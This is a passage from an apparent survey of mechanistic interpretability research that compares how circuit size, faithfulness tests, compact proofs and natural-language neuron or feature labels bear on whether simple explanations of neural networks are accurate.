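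### Changing the units changes the count

Many researchers had assumed that circuits made of ordinary neurons would be too large to be useful, which is one reason they trained sparse autoencoders. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model from Meta. The model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have".

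They found that earlier comparisons had measured neurons in the wrong place. In each layer, a matrix mixes the neurons' activity into the layer's output, and these comparisons had treated each number in the mixed output as a unit. Using the activity before the mixing made circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating each neuron's importance closed the remaining gap between neurons and sparse autoencoder features. About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly full performance, and ablating them removed nearly all of it.

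The model was the same throughout, so the hundredfold difference came entirely from where the researchers drew the boundaries between units. A circuit's size also depends on whether researchers count its connections. When Arora, Wu and colleagues started with the 1,000 most important neurons and removed the weakest connections between them, they needed about 100,000 edges to preserve just over 80% of the performance. That seems like too many for even a patient person to study, although a circuit of 200 neurons sounds manageable.

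Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, tried to reduce the number of connections without training a new model. They approximated a weight matrix as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. This creates a new set of units between the two matrices, and each unit reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs.

Suppose we split a matrix in GPT-2 small, with 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, into units. A dense unit reads from all the inputs and writes to all the outputs, which takes 3,840 edges, so a circuit of five dense units has 19,200 edges. A circuit of 50 sparse units with 100 edges each has 5,000. The dense circuit is ten times smaller if we count units but almost four times larger if we count edges.

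Yan and colleagues tested their method on GPT-2 small and several models from Alibaba's Qwen family, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Their circuits needed fewer edges than circuits made of transcoder features to reach the same performance. They also needed fewer edges than circuits from dense decompositions that reproduced the original matrix exactly, so the reduction came from the sparse connections and not just from dividing the matrix into new units. But the sparse version is an approximation, and making it sparser reduced the number of edges further while making it less faithful to the original model.

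Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 attention and neuron matrices in GPT-2 small and compared the result with a weight-sparse model of the kind Gao and colleagues had trained. The two had the same number of nonzero weights and almost the same loss. Ablating the circuit extracted from the weight-sparse model for the indirect-object task hardly hurt that model's performance, so the rest of the model could do the task without it. Sparse training therefore may not always produce separate, necessary circuits. The experiment doesn't directly test the Python results, however, because Yan and colleagues used ordinary web text, placed no limit on activity and searched for circuits differently.

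### From 257 neurons to six boxes

For larger models, readers usually see a simplified diagram. An attribution graph starts with everything that contributed to one answer. Researchers remove the components and connections whose estimated contribution falls below a threshold, then group the remaining components with similar roles into "supernodes". Lindsey and colleagues did this grouping by hand for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

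Arora, Wu and colleagues followed the same approach with the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer it, the model has to connect Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin. The researchers kept the 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens. From these they picked 23, partly because their descriptions were especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The final diagram is easy to follow, but it omits the other 234 neurons that passed the threshold.

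The researchers strengthened, weakened or reversed the activity of each group, and for five of the six this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the label. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named a state capital, but for a different state. Changing the "state" group did not change the top answer. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

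The six groups also match those that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku using different units. The researchers who sorted the neurons already knew which groups to look for, so the match may not mean that the two models work alike. Some neurons fit their group's label poorly. The "Dallas" group contains a neuron that responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons has the description "words ending in 'un'".

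In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found a way to test groupings of attention heads without relying on labels. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They used this test to score the groups that human researchers had published for five circuits. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a high score means that heads resemble the others in their group more than those outside it. The published groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, while random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The published groups therefore reflect real similarities, but the boundaries between them are much less sharp than they look in a diagram that puts each group in its own box.

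Others have begun to automate this step. *ADAG* (2026), by the team that traced the neurons in Llama, describes supernodes automatically and uses a language model to summarise the descriptions. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) also uses language models to label the graphs. This saves work, but a reader has to trust the grouping and the summary as well as the graph.

### Few parts that are hard to describe

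A circuit with few components can still be hard to understand. For example, a neuron might respond to opening quotation marks, French verbs and dates. In a circuit for closing strings, it is one node, and the label "opening quotation mark" describes it perfectly. On other text that label is wrong, and a full description would be a list of unrelated things. Gao and colleagues checked the nodes of their string-closing circuit on all kinds of code and found that some, but not all, kept exactly the same meaning. In their more complex circuits, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other jobs. They suggest that a little of this sharing may work better for the model.

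Attention heads can be just as hard to label. Earlier researchers had called one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. When Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. The label describes something the head does, but predictions based on it would be wrong more often than not.

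A component's label may also fail to explain why the component matters. Yan and colleagues labelled six important units in a circuit for comparing numbers, basing each label on the text that activated the unit most strongly. Four labels were about numbers, quantities or measurements, but the other two were about grammar and names. The researchers estimate that those two units also contribute to the comparison, but their labels don't explain how.

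It is harder to show that a component represents something for which people have no concept. A component that researchers can't interpret might represent one of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's "alien concepts", or it might just not have been studied for long enough. The modular addition networks, for example, seemed unreadable until researchers thought to look for circles.

### Language models as circuit explainers

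Explaining each component by hand is slow, so researchers have started to use language-model agents, which can run experiments on another model and interpret the results. Haklay and colleagues tested an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on six circuits that human experts had already explained. The agent's explanations often matched the experts', but so did those of a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and couldn't run its own experiments.

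The matches may partly reflect memory. When the researchers asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without giving it any data, it listed heads and their roles from the published account, though it didn't mention recognising the task while working as an agent. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy fell sharply when the researchers replaced most of the experimental results with noise. The correct answers used for comparison were also uncertain. Haklay and colleagues used a version of this circuit with 18 heads in six groups, the number left after excluding the eight backup heads.

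In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by using 84 small transformers that other researchers had built from known programs, such as sorting a list or finding the fraction of earlier tokens that are "x". The circuits had 163 components in total, or about two each. The agent received each circuit with example inputs and outputs. For each component, it made observations, proposed a role and tested the proposal by intervening on the component, with up to three attempts. The table shows the agent's results with four language models.

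| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right role for a component from five categories | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Score for describing a component in words, out of 100 | 46 | 58 | 59 | 25 |
| Correctly described what the whole circuit does | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

Always choosing the most common category would be right for 44% of components. The description scores are more informative, because an agent can pick the right category without knowing exactly what a component does. These circuits are tiny, and every component has a correct short description because it carries out a step of a known program. Even so, the best agent earned only 59 of 100 points for its descriptions.

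The three stronger models did better at describing the whole circuit than its parts. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because only component descriptions could earn partial credit, but the gap probably arises because an agent can often guess the task from the examples without understanding the mechanism. On 31 of the circuits, Khan and colleagues also tried Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, without their step-by-step procedure. It identified the task just as often, at 77%, although it intervened on the model in only 15 cases and never loaded it in four.

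The stronger models usually proposed roles that fitted their observations, but they had more trouble testing those roles. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests but often wrote code that didn't run. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its tests often covered only part of the proposed role. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, Claude's description score fell from 58 to 51, while GPT-5.4's barely changed.

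They also tried the agents on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B, a naturally trained model. The circuit has ten components, some of which seem to carry the answer even though intervening on them makes little difference. Human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct and two partly correct. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions of the small circuits, got only one right and seven wrong, often because it assumed that a component helped produce the answer when the component's activity only matched it.

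## Tests of whether smaller mechanistic explanations are more faithful

A circuit usually reproduces more of a model's behaviour when researchers include more components in it. They often measure this with a faithfulness score, which is calculated like the share of loss recovered but usually uses the gap between the model's scores for the right answer and a wrong one instead of the loss. A circuit scores 0 if it does no better than a fully ablated model, and 1 if it does as well as the full model.

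*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes how researchers usually choose a circuit's size. They rank the model's connections by estimated importance, then keep the smallest top-ranked set that reaches a target score, generally at least 80%. If the ranking is good, the score rises quickly as the first connections are added and then levels off. It can exceed 100%, because a circuit may leave out components that push the model towards wrong answers.

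This curve doesn't show whether simple explanations are more faithful. It compares a circuit with larger versions of itself, and the largest version is the whole model, so adding components will nearly always raise the score in the end. It is harder to compare a small explanation with a large one that has the same score. To tell which is closer to the true mechanism, researchers need another test, such as trying new kinds of input, checking the explanations against the model's own mistakes, or finding a proof that covers every input.

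### Simplified models on new data

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained two-layer transformers, with one attention head per layer, to close brackets. After `([]{`, for example, the next closing bracket has to be `}`. The training strings used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The first head seemed to compute how deeply nested each position was, and the second used this to find the most recent bracket still open.

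The researchers simplified the second head by compressing its queries and keys, the signals it compares to determine where to attend. With only four dimensions, the simplified model still made nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On arrangements that weren't in the training data, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Someone who studied only the simplified model would therefore have underestimated how well the original handled new arrangements.

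Another simplification had the opposite fault. Friedman and colleagues made the head attend only to the best-matching bracket, whereas the original also gave a little attention to others. The simplified version behaved like the original except on strings nested more deeply than any in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version did slightly better.

The compression failed partly because it kept only the directions in which the signals varied most over 1,000 training strings. A direction that hardly varies in those strings may still matter in others. The researchers found similar gaps in larger models that they trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages. The gaps seemed larger for predictions that depend on one precise feature, like matching a bracket, than for predictions that several nearby clues support. These models are all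 small, but the problem is general, since a good fit on familiar data did not reveal either failure.

### The mistakes that small circuits leave out

Another way to separate explanations that score equally well is to check whether they reproduce the model's mistakes, as a circuit should if it contains the mechanism behind the model's answers. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested this on the indirect-object task, in which GPT-2 small has to name the person who receives something. They checked only which of the two names in the prompt the model preferred. By that measure, the model was wrong on 884 of 100,000 prompts, far less often than the one in five found in another test, probably because it had only two answers to choose from.

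Because the model makes so few errors, a circuit that always gave the right name would agree with it on 99.1% of prompts without reproducing any of its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured agreement separately for the prompts the model got right and those it got wrong. The table shows their results for the hand-made circuit of 26 heads and for circuits from three automated search methods. In each test, they replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit with its average.

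| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness score | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 edges | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |

The hand-made circuit and the EAP-IG circuit have almost the same score, but the larger of the two reproduces nearly three times as many errors. With replacement values that the researchers optimised to match the model's output, Edge Pruning's score improves to 0.97 and EAP-IG scores 0.99, yet Edge Pruning reproduces 15% of the errors and EAP-IG reproduces 44%. Here the simpler of two explanations with similar scores is clearly less faithful. The methods differ in more than size, so size may not be the only reason.

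The three automated methods were designed to match all of the model's output probabilities, including on prompts where it was wrong. They may have reproduced errors poorly because the prompts included so few. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Gemma, a Google model, using multiple-choice science questions, where 38% of the examples used to find the circuit were errors. Even so, a circuit with 1% of the edges agreed with 80% of Gemma's right answers but only 54% of its wrong ones. In the indirect-object search, giving errors half of the total weight raised ACDC's agreement on errors from 9% to 37% but lowered its agreement on right answers from 99% to 91%.

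Part of the gap arises because models tend to make mistakes when two answers are nearly tied, and any small difference between the circuit and the model can then change the result. When the researchers compared right and wrong answers that were equally close, several gaps on the science questions shrank. For one circuit in Llama, agreement on right answers dropped from 80% to 47%, below its 55% agreement on errors. But the gaps remained for every circuit in the indirect-object task.

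To find what the hand-made circuit was missing, Zhang and colleagues then added 63 pairs of an attention head and a position in the text, chosen because they helped to reproduce errors. On 26,000 new prompts, the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14% to 75%, while agreement on right answers fell by 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind raised the share of errors reproduced to a median of only 29%, so the choice of components mattered as well as their number.

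One of the missing influences was the object that changes hands, which the usual three-step summary omits because it mentions only names. In the enlarged circuit, replacing information about the original object with information from a prompt about a "snack" corrected 107 of the 137 newly reproduced mistakes. The object information altered the heads that normally stop the model from repeating the giver's name. A circuit that omits this influence would not help someone find out why the model chose the wrong person.

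Not every small circuit fails in this way, and a larger one doesn't always score better. On a task about documenting Python functions, a circuit with 52 edges had a higher standard score than one with 500 edges (0.99 against 0.65) but reproduced fewer of the errors (37% against 69%). Zhang and colleagues treat error reproduction as a necessary but not sufficient test, since a circuit could give the same wrong answer for a different reason.

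### One circuit for two mechanisms

A circuit may also seem simple because it averages over inputs that the model handles differently. Most search methods estimate each connection's importance on every example and then take the mean, so they return one circuit however many mechanisms there are. Rai and colleagues tested this by mixing two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the prompt puts the key in box D and the rose in box C, and the model has to identify what box D contains.

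Each circuit kept 5% of the edges in Llama 3.1 8B. The circuit for addition alone had a faithfulness score of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, which is worse than ablating everything. The circuit for entity binding alone scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. The two tasks therefore seem to use different mechanisms, but a circuit from an equal mixture of both scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding.

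Of the edges in the mixed circuit, 28% belonged to both separate circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit and 55% only to the entity-binding circuit. The mixed circuit is not a single mechanism, even though counting edges would make it look simpler than two circuits with the same number of edges each.

The same thing can happen within what people regard as one task. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks, for example by changing the number of people in a sentence or the position of the item in question. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked for the other variant. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in seven, neither did. A circuit that Qwen2.5-7B used to retrieve the first item in a list scored 0.93 on that position but 0.27 on the eighth. One-way transfer could mean that one mechanism contains the other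 or that the two partly overlap.

Rai and colleagues' remedy, data-driven circuit discovery, records which edges seem to matter for each example, groups examples with similar patterns, and then finds a separate circuit for each group. In GPT-2 small, this divided a mixture of two tasks into seven groups, none of which contained examples from both. It also mostly separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither variant's circuit had worked for the other variant, and in four of those pairs the new circuits clearly covered different variants. For the less extreme pairs, the groups weren't consistently more informative than random ones, so Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses. If the groups are right, several circuits that each cover a narrow range of examples are more faithful than one that covers them all.

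### Smoother explanations of image classifiers

The trade-off between simplicity and faithfulness also appears in gradient maps, which researchers often use to explain image classifiers. A gradient map shows how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. These maps tend to look grainy, so many methods smooth them. SmoothGrad, for instance, averages the maps for many noisy copies of the image.

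Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured the complexity of an explanation map by its expected frequency, which is the average of the map's spatial frequencies weighted by how much each contributes to the map. Expected frequency is higher when brightness changes sharply from pixel to pixel than when it fades gradually. They estimated how much faithfulness a method loses, which they call the explanation gap, by how much the method changes the expected frequency of the plain gradient map.

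In one standard network with ReLU neurons, the plain map had a complexity of 0.390 (in scaled units) and SmoothGrad's had 0.286, a gap of 0.104. This gap is a limited measure of faithfulness because it equals the change in complexity, so any method that simplifies the map must score as less faithful by the same amount. Two very different maps could also have the same expected frequency, and the gap between them would then be zero.

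Mehrpanah and colleagues also trained a second network with a rounded version of ReLU that has no sharp corner. Its plain gradient map had a complexity of 0.202, lower than SmoothGrad achieved on the first network, and had no gap because it wasn't smoothed. Smoothing the map hardly changed it. An explanation can therefore be both simpler and faithful if the model changes. This resembles Rudin's advice to use an interpretable model from the start, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain the first network. A gradient map is also faithful only to the output's sensitivity to each pixel, and doesn't describe the steps between input and output.

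### Turning an explanation into a proof

The best evidence that simplicity and faithfulness can go together comes from a method that tests both at once. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) turns an explanation into a program that reads a model's weights and calculates an accuracy the model is guaranteed to reach. A record of the program's calculations proves that guarantee. If the explanation is wrong, the guaranteed accuracy is low but the guarantee still holds, because the program doesn't assume the explanation is correct.

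There are two trivial proofs of a lower bound on a model's accuracy. The first computes nothing and guarantees an accuracy of at least 0%. The second runs the model on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a long time and requires no understanding of the model. A good explanation should allow a proof that is much shorter than the second and still guarantees nearly the true accuracy.

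Gross and colleagues tried this on small transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one attention head and no neurons outside it. They trained 151 of these models from different random starting points, and the average accuracy was 99.92%. The mechanism has two steps:

1. The head attends more to larger numbers. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4.
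2. It copies the numbers it attends to into the output, in proportion to the attention.

If the input is 10, 30, 41, 40, the number 41 gets about 77% of the attention and 40 gets about 23%, so 41 gets the highest score.

There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. The table shows four proofs that use progressively more of this explanation. The last column gives the number of what Gross and colleagues call unexplained dimensions, the values someone would still have to measure to describe the model completely if the proof's assumptions were right. For the proof that uses no explanation, these are the scores for each of the 64 possible answers to every input.

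| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it runs every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| The model's separate paths for attending and copying, and the fact that order barely matters | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also, that attention depends on a number's size and hardly at all on the last number in the input | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
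| Attention as a single signal for size, with a rough limit on everything else that affects it | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

The second proof is much shorter because it checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. To cover 10, 30, 41, 20, for example, it checks inputs such as 10, 10, 41, 20 and 30, 30, 41, 20. Gross and colleagues prove that if the model is right on all the relevant simpler inputs, it must also be right on the original. This reduces the computation about four-million-fold and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points.

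The third proof groups together numbers well below the largest, since they get little attention, and assumes that copying them does as much harm as possible, so it doesn't have to check every value of the third number. This is a severe form of ablation, because it replaces an unexplained part with whatever would damage the answer most rather than with the part's average. The guaranteed accuracy falls to 70%, even though the model's real accuracy hasn't changed.

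In this example, shorter proofs use more understanding of the model but give weaker guarantees. The explanation is only nearly right, so a proof that relies on it more has to allow for more of what it leaves out. If the head's attention depended only on the size of each number, treating it as a single signal would lose nothing.

### How far a guarantee measures faithfulness

This suggests grading explanations by comparing proofs of equal length, where the proof with the higher guarantee should rest on the more faithful explanation. Gross and colleagues tested this by measuring how strongly the signal for size dominated everything else that affects attention in each of the 151 models. On average, it was about 620 times as strong as the next-strongest component. Proofs that treated attention as a single signal gave higher guarantees for models in which the size signal was more dominant. For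 the type of proof with the clearest trend, differences in dominance accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantee.

The grade also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. Suppose that when the last number is 5, one part of a model adds 0 points to the right answer's lead and another part adds 10. When the last number is 6, the first part adds 10 and the second adds 0. The lead is 10 in both cases, but a proof that takes the worst case for each part separately guarantees only a lead of 0, because it uses 5 for the first part and 6 for the second. Gross and colleagues avoid some of this underestimate by moving the average effect of one part into the calculation for the other. Without this step, the guarantee in the third row of the table would be 35% instead of 70% for about the same amount of computation, even though the explanation of the model would be no less faithful.

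A more basic problem is that a proof may have to count small errors in full even when they mostly cancel. If 100 parts of a network each add an error of 0.1 in a random direction, the total error will typically be about 1. A proof that doesn't show why the errors cancel has to allow for a total of 10. Later parts of the network can also magnify the errors of earlier ones. The signal that controls attention in these models comes from multiplying four matrices. Approximating the final product causes only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, their upper limit on the error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee useless.

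They suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors stay small. If so, an explanation that leaves out only noise could describe what a large network normally does very well, yet guarantee almost nothing about it. One possible response is to estimate what usually happens instead of the worst case, but the result would be weaker than a proof.

### Rival explanations of the same networks

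Compact proofs can also compare explanations that different researchers have proposed for the same network. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, by Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, does this for networks that learn to combine shuffles of five cards. Given two of the 120 possible shuffles, the network has to identify the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. The task is similar to modular addition but more complicated, because the order of the shuffles matters.

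Two earlier teams had studied such networks and described different algorithms. Wu and colleagues found a structure that both had missed. Groups of neurons use a small set of points, and every shuffle just rearranges those points. The main example has five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, one for each card. As a result, the score for a possible answer *z* to the pair *x*, *y* depends almost entirely on the combination *x*⁻¹*zy*⁻¹, where *x*⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes *x*. This combination leaves the cards in their original order if and only if *z* is correct.

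That symmetry makes a short proof possible. The program builds an idealised network that has the symmetry exactly, calculates how far ahead the right answer is, and checks whether the real network is close enough to the idealised one to give the same result. For 45% of the networks, the program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% and ran three times as fast as trying every pair. Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone.

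In this case the more detailed explanation gave the shorter proof, because the extra detail was a regularity that saved work. This is good evidence for the new account in the networks where it succeeded. In the other 55% of the networks, either the account is incomplete or the proof gives too loose a guarantee. The failure of the older accounts is weaker evidence against them, since the researchers who proposed them might have found better proofs. Yip and colleagues found with modular addition that even a good explanation can give a loose guarantee.

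Ayonrinde and Jaburi see compact proofs as a way to evaluate explanations from any source for both accuracy and simplicity. But simplicity here means that a computer can check the proof quickly, which it can do even if the proof takes two million multiplications. The explanation in terms of points and symmetries is harder for most people to follow than a vague sentence about combining shuffles. So far, the clearest successes involve one-layer networks and tasks small enough for researchers to check the answer by brute force.

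### How the choice of test affects the result

Researchers who don't have a proof have to rely on ablation, and then the verdict depends on how they do it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, list six choices:

- the size of the components, such as whole attention heads or single features
- whether to ablate components or the connections between them
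- what to put in their place, such as zero, an average, noise or a value from another input
- whether to do this at every position in the text or only at some
- whether to damage a normal run of the model or repair a damaged one
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it

They compared several well-known circuit studies and found that no two made all of these choices the same way. Comparing scores across papers therefore doesn't show which circuit is more faithful.

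In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a circuit's score could depend heavily on how they replaced the activity in the rest of the model. The hand-made indirect-object circuit scored 0.96 when they used averages, but only 0.64 when they used activity from another prompt. With the second method, the circuit also reproduced more of the model's errors, 41% instead of 15%, while its agreement on right answers fell to 91%. The hand-made circuit did worse than ACDC's when the replacement values came from other prompts, but better when the researchers optimised the values.

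Even a rule for breaking ties can create an apparent discovery. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) studied models that suggest the next step in simple logical proofs. It listed the ten most important attention heads in a dense model and in one where three quarters of the weights were zero. The overlap, meaning the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either, averaged 0.67. Two lists that share eight of their ten heads have about this much overlap, so the models seemed to use much the same circuit.

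But many heads had equal scores, and the program had broken ties in order of head number, which tended to put the same heads on both lists. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, using the same models and scores, the average overlap fell to 0.028, or about one shared head in every two comparisons.

In Sheng and Fu's experiments, the size of a circuit was more stable than the set of components in it. They compared models that had started reinforcement learning from three different earlier stages of training, and ranked them by the share of components in their circuits. The ranking stayed the same when they repeated the search or changed how they represented attention. For one kind of circuit, however, it changed when they raised the permitted loss from 0.04 to 0.08. A claim that one model has a smaller circuit than another may therefore hold only for a particular standard of performance.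 Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report their extraction and tie-breaking rules, along with the overlap they would expect by chance.

### When many explanations pass the same test

Even when researchers agree on a test, several explanations may pass it. Méloux and colleagues found this in their tiny XOR network, both when they listed its circuits and when they started from the algorithm. XOR can be written in several ways, such as "one or the other, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They took two such formulas and looked for places in the network where swapping internal values always had the effects that the formula predicted. They found such places for both formulas, 159 in total, so testing internal steps didn't single out one algorithm either.

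Larger networks can have the same problem. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports two sub-networks of a language model that both do the indirect-object task perfectly and meet the usual standards for a circuit, but share only 4.1% of their parts. Chen and colleagues searched for circuits that overlapped as little as possible, so although such pairs exist, an ordinary search might not find them often.

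There is a reasonable statistical argument for choosing the simplest explanation that passes the tests. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads can form about 480 million sets of five but about 3 × 10²⁸ sets of 26. A search through the sets of 26 is more likely to find one that fits the test prompts by chance, so a match from a small circuit can be stronger evidence. Training may also favour some kinds of simplicity, as the penalty on large weights did in the modular addition network.

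But if an explanation might match a model by luck, that is a reason to test it more, and researchers who have the model's weights can always run it on more inputs. Training doesn't minimize the number of components either, and a penalty on large weights may even lead a network to spread a calculation over many components. The search can also be biased. If researchers look for the smallest circuit that scores 80%, they will tend to find one that barely reaches 80% and leaves out backup components and those that matter mainly when the model is wrong.

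Méloux and colleagues doubt that Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, can settle which of several competing explanations is right. They ask why one extra node should rule out an entirely different explanation. They suggest stricter tests, such as requiring a causal reason for each part an explanation omits. Alternatively, researchers could accept several explanations if each supports the predictions or changes they need.

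More than one explanation may be true. If a model contains two sub-networks that can each do a task alone, an accurate explanation includes both. An explanation that covered only the smaller one would be simpler and would pass the usual tests, but an engineer who disabled only that sub-network to stop the behaviour might find that the model still did the task.

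## Explanations in words, from feature labels to a model's own account

Researchers can test a circuit or a proof directly against a network's weights. To test an explanation in words, they first have to decide what it predicts, and two readers may disagree about that. But most people who use AI models will only see this kind of explanation, so it matters whether a short one can be right.

### Rebuilding a formula from its description

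Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, measured how much detail a description of a formula needs. They used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of data. One language model described the formula in words, and a second tried to reconstruct it from the description alone. The description passed if the original and reconstructed formulas gave nearly the same results on 200 inputs.

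The describer started at the least detailed level and moved to the next only after a failure. The table shows the levels at which the 250 runs first passed, calculated from the percentages that Mayrhuber and colleagues report.

| What the description had to contain | Runs that first passed |
|---|---|
| The overall trend | 10 |
| Each term and the direction of its effect | 133 |
| The relative size of the effects as well | 33 |
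| Curves and interactions as well | 23 |
| A full mathematical account of every term | 11 |
| No level passed | 40 |

Overall, 84% of runs passed, most at the second-lowest level of detail. Larger formulas tended to need more detail, but the correlation was only 0.28, so size accounted for about 8% of the variation. In four of the five data sets, the level varied more between repeated runs on the same formula than between different formulas.

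The names of the levels may be misleading, so this result may support short explanations less than it seems to. For the formula *y* = 3*a* − 2*b*, the description "*y* rises with *a* and falls with *b*" names each term and its direction, but it fits infinitely many formulas. To pass a numerical test, the second model must have either got the 3 and the 2 from the description or guessed them. After a wrong attempt, it could also try again with its own formula and the size of its error, so part of the information came from the test.

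The formulas had only 3 to 17 nodes (variables, numbers and operations). The same model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, both wrote and read the descriptions, and it may be unusually good at reading its own phrasing. No people read the descriptions. Mayrhuber and colleagues add that the correlation may reflect the wording of their prompts as much as the formulas. The correlation could also be too low, because the 40 failed runs have no passing level to correlate with size, and failures were most common in a data set with some of the largest formulas.

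The test compares only outputs, so (*a* + *b*)² and *a*² + 2*ab* + *b*² would count as the same formula even though they are computed in different steps. A formula can also pass while fitting the data poorly. In one data set, 90% of runs passed even though the formulas explained only 12% to 30% of the variance.

### What a one-line label predicts

A label for a neuron or feature is much shorter than these descriptions, and it describes something nobody designed. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They sampled 300 neurons from the 0.6% whose labels scored best with a simulator.

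Even these labels were often wrong. On average, a neuron responded to 64% of the test phrases that its label covered, and the label covered only 50% of the phrases that activated the neuron. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

Labels with higher scores weren't more accurate either. The correlation between score and accuracy was about −0.1. Huang and colleagues explain why with the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is labeled "years 2000 and 2001". The scoring procedure used five passages that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. Random passages hardly ever mention 2001, so the label could get a perfect score despite being half wrong.

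Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the labelled neurons in the way the labels imply. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model answers 2024. If certain neurons represent the year, replacing their activity with the values they take on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks, swapping the activity of the neurons with the best-scoring labels for a concept had about as much effect as doing so for random neurons. Neurons chosen because their activity closely followed the relevant words had a much larger effect, so useful neurons existed, but the labels were a poor guide to them. The researchers found no task where changing a single neuron was enough, which suggests that individual neurons were also the wrong unit to label.

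Some of the difficulty comes from vague wording. For example, it is unclear whether the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. More than 30% of the labels contained the phrase "related to".

### Longer labels and more specific ones

Most recent work labels the features of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, tested labels for more than 28,000 features from over 600 autoencoders. A language model received a feature's label and three passages in which the feature's activity was low, medium and high, and had to rank the passages by that activity. Random guessing would be right one time in six. With the labels, the language model was right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features that account for the most activity, and 64.1% of the time for the rest. The labels are therefore informative,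 but slightly less so for the features that matter most in explaining the activity of the model being studied.

Ranking how active a feature is tests its label more strictly than asking whether the feature is active at all. Zhang and Wang made 80 artificial features and gave each two labels, one correct and one that swapped high and medium activity. The correct label scored higher for all 80 features on their ranking test, but for at most 22 on yes-or-no tests.

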